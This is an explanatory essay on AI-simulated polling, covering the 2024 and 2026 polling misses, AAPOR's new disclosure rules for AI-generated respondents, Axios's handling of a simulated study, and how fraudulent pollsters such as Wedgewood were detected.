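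The overall forecast is even less informative. On the day Aaru gave Harris a 50.5% chance of winning, Silver Bulletin gave her 48.2%, which left Trump with about 49.5% and 51.8%, respectively. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to have the right odds should have concluded, after Trump won, that there was about a 51% chance that Silver Bulletin's were right. Even if they were, it would typically take nearly 3,000 such elections for the results to favor them over Aaru's by 20 to 1.

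Forecasters who interviewed people also leaned slightly towards Harris, with odds similar to those from simulations. In *Our final report on the US presidential election* (2024), the polling company Focaldata gave her a 55% chance as of 4 November and had her winning Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania.

But Fink's defence can't support his claim in the same interview that AI polling was "still more accurate" than the traditional kind. If the result was a coin flip, it couldn't show whether Aaru was better or worse than traditional polls.

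The table gives some support to the idea that simulations repeat the polls' errors. Aaru's odds and the polling averages rank the states in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. Aaru's agents read the news until the Sunday before the election, and that news included many polls. If the polls affected their answers, the simulation partly copied what it was supposed to replace. The similarity could also come from how the states had voted in earlier elections, and seven states are too few to tell which explanation is right.

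Aaru's agents reacted quite differently from poll respondents when a gunman shot Trump in July 2024. A large share of the agents immediately switched to him, and many switched back within hours as they read more about the shooter. Pasek and colleagues say that real polls moved only slightly after that summer's events, including the attempts on Trump's life. The agents' swings look more like overreaction than a sign that the system could follow opinion almost in real time, which is how Albergotti presented them.

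### The miss of November 2026

The midterms made the political version of the story harder to defend. Many people expected polls to underestimate Republicans again. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes the Atlantic writer Marc Novicoff as saying that Democratic voters saw good numbers and "braced for disappointment".

The 2026 midterm polls underestimated Democrats, not Republicans. *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong* (2026), by former YouGov president Peter Kellner, puts the Democrats' average lead in the final national polls at 8.8 points, when the result was heading for about 14. That estimate fits the count at the time. Political Wire's *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote* (2026) reports a lead of 13.5 points with more than 116 million votes counted, and Kellner expected most of the remaining ballots to help Democrats. The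 polls had pointed to about 235 Democratic seats in the House. By 22 November the party had won at least 258, its largest majority since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026).

Chance can't explain a miss like this. A single poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 6 points on the gap between the parties, but an average of 20 such polls has a margin of only about 1.4 points.

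Kellner calls it the biggest national miss in any presidential or midterm election this century. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, ranks it fourth since 1998, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. Both can be right, because Kellner looks only at the national vote, while Morris also includes individual races for the Senate, House and governor. By Morris's measure, Democrats beat their polls by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8.

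The polling error had already changed direction a year earlier. RealClearPolling's *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday* describes the same error in the November 2025 elections. In New Jersey, the Republican candidate for governor won 31% of Latino voters, compared with Trump's 46% the year before.

This record counts against the idea that pollsters adjust their numbers to help Democrats, since they would have had to stop just when it mattered. But it doesn't show that pollsters have solved the problem of missing Trump's voters, because he wasn't on the ballot in 2026 and polls didn't have that problem in the 2018 and 2022 midterms either.

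### Young voters, minorities and turnout

Kellner divides the error roughly in half. The first part comes from voters under 30, who favored Democrats by 41 points in a New York Times analysis of 25,000 voters. The polls that published a breakdown by age showed a lead of around 20 points. An error of 21 points in this group would add 2.5 points to the national error if under-30s were about 12% of voters, which is plausible for a midterm.

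The other part of the error comes from ethnic minorities. Polls gave Democrats leads of about 65 points among Black voters and 20 among Asian voters, while the Times analysis found 80 and 30. Kellner estimates that this difference added about two points to the error nationally, and more in Texas and the Carolinas, where Democrats beat their Senate polls by more than in the mostly white states they gained. He probably counts some of the error twice, because young Black voters belong to both groups.

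His explanation identifies which voters the polls got wrong, but not why. He suspects pollsters recruit the wrong mix of young people. Morris thinks the better pollsters reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote.

Morris's main evidence comes from his own surveys with Verasight. He weighted the full sample of adults to match Trump's 1.5-point win in 2024, but those who said they would definitely vote in 2026 had favored Harris by 5.2 points. That almost exactly matches the makeup of the actual electorate, according to The Voter Poll, a large survey of people who voted. The same respondents favored Democrats for Congress by 15.2 points, close to the result. The likely-voter models that relied most on people's voting history seem to have done worst.

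Such a model can fail by underestimating how many new voters will turn out. Suppose that one voter in ten skipped the previous election, and that these new voters favor Democrats by 48 points while everyone else favors them by 10. The true lead is 13.8 points, but a model that assumes new voters will be only 2% of the electorate will estimate a lead of 10.8. The 48-point margin matches Morris's final poll, in which people who hadn't voted in 2024 backed Democrats by 70% to 22%.

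This may reconcile the two explanations, since people who seldom vote are often young. But Verasight collected the answers for Morris's surveys and also advertises itself as a primary data contributor to The Voter Poll, so the two may agree partly because they used the same panel. Morris also concedes that his test would miss it if Trump voters who had switched to Democrats were less willing to take surveys.

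### Remembering a vote for Trump

Pollsters' efforts to fix the earlier misses may have contributed to the 2024 miss. Nearly three-quarters of the pollsters who answered Pasek and colleagues' questionnaire had used past votes in their weighting at least sometimes in 2024.

Weighting by past vote assumes that people report it correctly. Raw Story's *Pollster flags Trump voter phenomenon* (2026) describes a test that Morris published in October. Verasight asks people how they voted when they join its panel, so he could compare those records with what 2,028 members said later. About 3% of the recorded Trump voters said that they had voted for Harris, more than double the share of recorded Harris voters who said that they had voted for Trump. Almost all the recorded Trump voters who changed their answer planned to vote Democratic.

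Suppose a perfect sample contains 500 Trump voters and 500 Harris voters. All the Harris voters and 50 of the Trump voters now support Democrats, so Democrats lead by 550 to 450, or 10 points. If five of those 50 claim to have voted for Harris, the pollster sees 495 Trump voters and 505 Harris voters, and weights each group back to 500. The 495 reported Trump voters are slightly more loyal to Republicans than the original 500, so the Democratic lead falls to about 9.1 points.

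Morris had estimated the real effect in September at about 0.8 points, which would be roughly a sixth of the national miss. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the October comparison rests on 22 people who switched one way and 11 who switched the other. In *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*, Morris and Nir (2026) still defend weighting by past vote and mostly blame the likely-voter models. Morris's final poll, which used recalled votes, had Democrats ahead by 12 points and was closer to the result than the average.

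### Relying on the last election

The polling misses of 2024 and 2026 went in opposite directions but shared a cause. In both years, pollsters underestimated people who had not voted in the previous presidential election, a group that leaned Republican in 2024 and heavily Democratic in 2026. A year before the midterms, Pasek and colleagues had warned that forcing a sample to match the past electorate could make a poll less responsive to real change.

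Simulations can have this fault in a stronger form, so ZeroHedge's comparison has some merit. Verasight's simulated Senate voters, which its researchers had matched to the 2024 results, leaned even further towards Republicans than the polls did. Simulated voters don't refuse to answer, but the operator still has to decide who will vote and whether they have changed their minds, and the last election is the easiest guide to both.

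The evidence doesn't show that simulated polls consistently underestimate Trump's support. The models in the 2025 test that FlowingData summarizes were too negative about him, but the two simulations of the 2026 midterms missed in opposite directions. Readers therefore can't correct a simulated poll by assuming it underestimates him.

Ben Warner of Electric Twin has said that his system would be useful for modelling turnout, the part pollsters seem to have got wrong in 2026. A simulation that predicted the surge of new voters would be valuable even to people who dislike silicon sampling, and a company could test its system by publishing a turnout forecast before the next election. Pollsters could start more simply, by looking at the answers of people who say they will definitely vote. In Morris's surveys those answers nearly matched the result, and the pollsters who did badly may have had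 similar answers in their own data.

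## Whether labelling is enough

A label could stop readers from mistaking a simulation for a survey, though it can't make the simulation more accurate. Nearly everyone in this argument thinks publishers should disclose simulated respondents, but people disagree about whether a publisher who does so may still call the result a poll.

The case for relying on labels is that readers already handle published numbers that don't come from a count. Newspapers can print a model's election forecast without misleading anyone because readers know from the word "forecast" what it is. If simulated figures were labelled as clearly, readers could decide how much weight to give them, and a charity that can't afford a survey could still publish an estimate.

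*AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article from The Conversation reposted by AM 920 The Answer, favours simulations that are openly disclosed and don't replace people. It also points out that developers in other fields check synthetic data against reality. A carmaker may train a self-driving system on artificial street scenes, but it tests the car thoroughly in the real world before letting it onto public roads. By that standard, the publisher of a simulated figure should label it and also show how well the same system has predicted real answers.

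The argument against relying on labels is that "poll" is itself a label, and a much more prominent one. A reader who sees "poll", "respondents" and "88% of Americans" will assume that real people were asked, and that impression has to be corrected by a note at the end. Notes also get lost when other people repeat the numbers. Heartland Forward disclosed Aaru's method, but both Axios stories first appeared without the disclosure. For anything that reaches the press, this seems the stronger argument.

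### What the AAPOR code requires

AAPOR, the main professional association for American pollsters, now asks researchers to label AI-generated answers and not to call them a poll. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which its members amended in June, defines participants and respondents as human beings. Answers from AI, including digital twins, don't count as participants, and anyone who includes them in a study of public opinion must identify them as AI-made. The code reserves "poll", "survey" and similar terms for data that come primarily from people. Researchers "must" identify AI-generated cases but only "should not" call them a poll, so the rule about terms is perhaps weaker.

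Researchers also have to disclose how they generated any AI answers, how many responses came from humans, and whether anyone checked the AI's output. They must make a reasonable effort to put this information where readers can find it without following several links.

The changes to AAPOR's code were not a reply to the essay. AAPOR reviews the code every five years (*Call for Comments*, 2026). It sent members the proposed changes on 25 March, 12 days before the essay and only six days after the first Axios story, so that story can hardly have prompted them either. The March draft of *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* already had the two important definitions. AAPOR revised the draft after hearing from members and put the new version to a vote on 6 May (*Your Vote Matters*, 2026).

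| Subject | March draft | June code |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI-generated cases are participants | No | No |
| "Poll" and "survey" for AI-generated data | Researchers should not use them | The same |
| Samples that mix people and AI | Researchers must state that they combined sources | They must also tell readers that not all participants were human |
| Studies that used no AI to collect or process data | Researchers must say so | No statement required |

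Dropping the last requirement probably weakened the code. The draft required pollsters that had used no AI to say so, so a missing statement would have been a warning sign. Now, if a methodology doesn't mention AI, readers can't tell whether the pollster used none or failed to disclose it. A dishonest firm could lie under either version, but a false statement is easier to hold against it than silence.

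### Who has to follow it

According to AAPOR's *Who We Are*, every member signs the code. The association expects all other opinion researchers to follow it too, but they haven't promised to. The code doesn't govern journalists.

Anyone can complain to AAPOR about a violation of its code, and AAPOR keeps the complaint confidential. The complaint can name a person or a firm, and it must cite the section of the code at issue. Someone who objected only to the word "poll" would have to cite a definition, since the rule about that word isn't among the pledges that members make.

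The process can be slow. Research Live's *AAPOR calls out Strategic Vision over poll disclosure* describes an older case in which AAPOR spent more than a year asking a polling firm for basic details such as its response rates. AAPOR then filed a complaint, received a partial answer, and publicly found the firm in violation. The chair of its standards committee stressed that the investigation had not examined whether the polls were accurate.

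Publicity of this kind can hurt a pollster that depends on its reputation with other pollsters, but it would probably matter less to a start-up that sells simulations to businesses. The code still has some indirect force, because poll aggregators borrow from it. FiftyPlusOne says its standards derive partly from AAPOR's, and an aggregator can remove a firm's numbers the same day.

### What the task force recommended

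AAPOR had also commissioned a report on AI, which came out in May. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) calls simulating answers the riskiest of the core tasks it considers, but the risk depends on the use. Researchers can fairly safely use simulated answers to test a questionnaire, for instance to find a question that sends people to the wrong page. Filling gaps in real data is riskier, because the model may extrapolate in ways nobody can inspect. Replacing people altogether is riskier still, and the task force says the field has no consensus on when, if ever, it is acceptable.

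Rothschild and colleagues also suspect that simulations are least accurate for the people who cost most to interview, for whom simulation would save the most money. They avoid the term "synthetic sample" because a company that generates answers hasn't sampled anyone.

They propose two levels of disclosure. At a minimum, researchers should report what the AI did, whether and how people checked its work, and how many humans responded. They advise against reporting the number of AI instances because it is a poor measure of data quality. A company that followed this advice would report "0 human respondents" instead of "50,000 simulated respondents".

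The second level covers the model's name and version, its settings and its prompts. The task force strongly encourages researchers to publish these but doesn't require it. This is a significant gap for simulations, because the order of the facts in a prompt can greatly change a topline. A publisher could meet the minimum standard without letting anyone check for this effect.

The task force was developing an online form to make disclosure easier. A researcher who has kept good records should need only a few minutes to fill it in, and can use the answers to write a statement of methods.

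The report includes a model statement for a study with 500 synthetic responses. It contains the date, the population the responses should represent, the product used, the kind of data behind it and a warning that no margin of error is possible. This is much better than what Heartland Forward published. But the statement never makes explicit that nobody answered any questions, even though the number of human respondents is one of the required items. Adding "No people took part" would make this clear.

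The task force wrote for people who design surveys and imposed no requirements on vendors such as Aaru. Its members had differing professional interests. Jenny Marlar, one of the two chairs, also co-wrote Gallup's announcement of its work with Simile, while other members came from Pew and SSRS, which survey real people.

### What Axios's note leaves out

The code doesn't bind Axios, but its list of disclosures is a useful test of the corrected item and its one-line editor's note.

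| What a reader might want to know | In the corrected item? |
|---|---|
| Who commissioned the research | Yes, Heartland Forward |
| What kind of company Aaru is | Yes, "an AI simulation research firm" |
| That Aaru simulated the answers in this study | Only by inference |
| That no people answered | No |
| How Aaru generated the answers | No |
| Whether anyone checked them against real answers | No |
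| What the method's limitations are | No |
| When Axios made the change | No |

The note describes the company rather than the study. An AI simulation firm could also run ordinary surveys, so a reader could take the description as background about Aaru's main business.

Axios called the research "new findings" in that item, not a poll, so AAPOR's rule about words would have changed the title of Heartland Forward's summary but not Axios's sentence. The misleading part is the claim that the findings "show that a majority of people trust" their doctors and nurses. Axios could have written that an AI simulation by Aaru predicts most people would say they trust them. That sentence is about as long as the original, and anyone who copied it would copy the label too.

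Two duties in the code that don't mention AI fit this episode better than the new definitions. Researchers must tell clients what to disclose when they publish results. They must also correct factual misrepresentations of their data, including those made by a client, in a forum as close as possible to where they appeared. A company in Aaru's position that followed the code would have advised Heartland Forward on what to disclose in its press release and asked Axios to correct the second story as well as the first.

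### The sample of 373 people and 114 agents

The Public Sentiment Institute's hybrid sample is a harder case, because the firm did interview people. The 114 AI agents made up 23% of the 487 respondents. The firm disclosed them in its methodology and released the results in March, before AAPOR changed the code.

Under the June code, the firm could probably call the whole thing a poll, because its data came primarily from people. It would have to give the number of human responses, explain how it generated the others, and tell readers that not all the participants were human. (That wording is odd, since the code defines participants as human.) So 50+1, which excludes any poll with simulated respondents, is stricter than the profession's rules.

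Readers still couldn't work out from these disclosures what the 373 people said. Suppose the firm reports that 45% of the combined sample, or 219 of 487, supports a candidate, without any weighting. If all 114 agents supported the candidate, only 105 of the 373 people did, or 28%. If none of the agents did, 219 of the people did, or 59%. Neither extreme is likely. If support was 10 points higher among the agents than among the people, including the agents would have raised the result by 2.3 points, well within the margin of error for 373 people.

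The simple remedy is to publish the result for the human respondents alone next to the combined result. Readers could then see what the agents had changed, and a firm might question whether it needed the agents if they had changed almost nothing. The code requires separate descriptions of each sample but doesn't clearly require separate results.

Disclosure also depends on the firm's honesty. On 13 August the Public Sentiment Institute released another of its Florida polls and stated that no candidate or outside group had paid for it. The institute had taken money from James Fishback's campaign two months earlier.

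### Simulated polls and invented ones

After Median Strategies admitted inventing its polls that month, AAPOR (2026) objected that "no individuals responded to survey questions". Nobody answered questions for Aaru's maternal health study either, but Aaru ran a procedure that somebody could test, and Heartland Forward disclosed it, however badly. Median ran no procedure and pretended to have interviewed voters. A company that ran a simulation but presented the answers as interviews would also be committing fraud, so the label matters a great deal, even if it doesn't turn a simulation into a poll.

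Headlines about "fake polls" blur this distinction. Some of the criticism in the fraud cases was also about wording. A post on the University of Michigan's CPS Blog argued that the news media were wrong to call the source of Median's numbers a pollster or even a company.

Disclosure rules worked fairly well against Median. Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026), in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*, report that The New York Times and 50+1 left out Median's polls because Median hadn't published basic information and didn't reply to questions. But the numbers still spread elsewhere. The Los Angeles mayor, Karen Bass, shared a Median poll showing her about 12 points ahead, and on the prediction market Kalshi, the price of a bet on her winning rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes of Median's post.

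Mary Radcliffe, head of research at 50+1, admitted at the time that Median "could have come up with plausible answers to my questions". Wedgewood Polls had already done so. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) say in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* that Wedgewood gave them two names, and they confirmed that one of the two had worked in polling before. Wedgewood's statement of methods looked normal. Greenwood (2026) reports in *'It's Misinformation'* that Wedgewood also answered questions from The New York Times about its staff, sampling, weighting and funding.

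Disclosure rules alone would therefore not have caught Wedgewood, which made the required disclosures but lied in them. *Another fraudulent pollster is out of business* (Clement, 2026) describes how 50+1 caught it. Wedgewood had released a poll showing a surprisingly close Senate race in Mississippi just hours after a well-known forecaster changed its rating of the contest. 50+1 asked for the raw data and found that the sample matched the population suspiciously well for an opt-in survey without quotas.

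50+1 then paid $900 for its own poll of Mississippi, using the same questions and panel provider, Pollfish. White people made up 48% of its raw sample, compared with 67% of Wedgewood's. The identification codes gave stronger evidence. In 50+1's real data, one code rose roughly in step with the time at which people finished the survey, but in Wedgewood's file the two were unrelated.

The disclosures did help here, since 50+1 could buy a comparison only because Wedgewood had named its supposed panel provider. Even a false disclosure gives a checker something specific to test. But Decision Desk HQ alone had listed 17 Wedgewood polls, and checking that many at $900 each would cost about $15,000.

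Simpler checks also worked. Real Clear Politics told Clement that it had left Wedgewood out because the firm had a placeholder website, no track record and no list of staff. These tests are crude and would exclude some honest newcomers. 50+1 now plans to meet new pollsters in person or by video and perhaps to review more raw data. Pollsters that named no staff on their websites, including Wedgewood, accounted for 14% of the polls The New York Times was tracking on Congress and competitive Senate races.

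Fraud of this kind predates language models. Morris (2026) recalls that the firm Research 2000 faked an approval tracker for the website Daily Kos for more than a year during Barack Obama's presidency. But he thinks AI tools have made it trivial to produce convincing paperwork and tables. A dishonest firm could presumably also use silicon sampling to produce the individual answers. Simulated respondents tend to agree with one another too much, so an aggregator might detect the fraud, but only with access to the raw data.

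A poll can hurt a candidate even when the motive behind it is unclear. Mallory McMorrow, who dropped out of a Democratic primary in Michigan, told followers that her fundraising had "dried up" after a Wedgewood poll in late June put her support in single digits. A badly wrong simulation could do the same. If its publisher labelled it as a simulation, donors would at least have a reason to wait for another poll.

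AI platforms' use of Wedgewood's numbers also gives a rough idea of how often they would repeat such a label. Innovating for the Public Good found the numbers in 869 answers from AI platforms. Of 122 such answers about races in Georgia, 34 presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey, and only 23 of the 122 gave the sample size. None of the answers reviewed questioned the pollster. If the platforms repeated a label such as "simulated" as often as they gave the sample size, about four in five of the Georgia answers would leave it out.

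### Rules for newsrooms

The clearest rules on simulated polls since March have come from aggregators and AAPOR. News organizations described more general standards after the Median affair. The Associated Press said it checks any poll for transparency and sound methods before writing about it. The New York Times said it expects pollsters to publish basic information about how they conducted a poll and who was behind it. Neither organization mentioned simulated respondents in its statement. A well-documented simulation could pass a transparency test, so an editor would have to decide whether a study with no respondents can count as sound polling.

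Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, warned broadcasters that airing "Fake Polls and Suppression Polls" could breach their obligations, in a post quoted in TALKERS's *FCC Chair Carr Threatens Media Over “Fake Polls”* (2026). *FCC head Brendan Carr targets broadcasters for airing false polls* (Rowe, 2026) links the warning to Wedgewood's confession. The warning was a regulator's threat, not a newsroom rule, and the quoted text doesn't define a fake poll.

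Carr's warning seems to have little basis in law. Keys (2026) points out in *FCC's Carr engages in election interference with baseless threat about polls* that stations may legally report polls they know or believe to be legitimate, and until 20 October many people believed Wedgewood's were. The warning also wouldn't apply to Axios, which published its stories online, not on a licensed station.

AAPOR's advice to journalists is more useful. In its August statement, it urged them to ask about a poll's methods, especially when the results are "novel or unexpected". After Wedgewood's confession, AAPOR (2026) again condemned the fabrication of data. The advice to journalists suits frauds like the Mississippi poll, which was exposed by its surprising result, better than it suits simulations, because a language model tends to produce the answer that people already expect. Few reporters would be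 surprised to read that most Americans trust nurses, for example. Reporters would do better to ask how many people answered a poll, whether or not its results are surprising.
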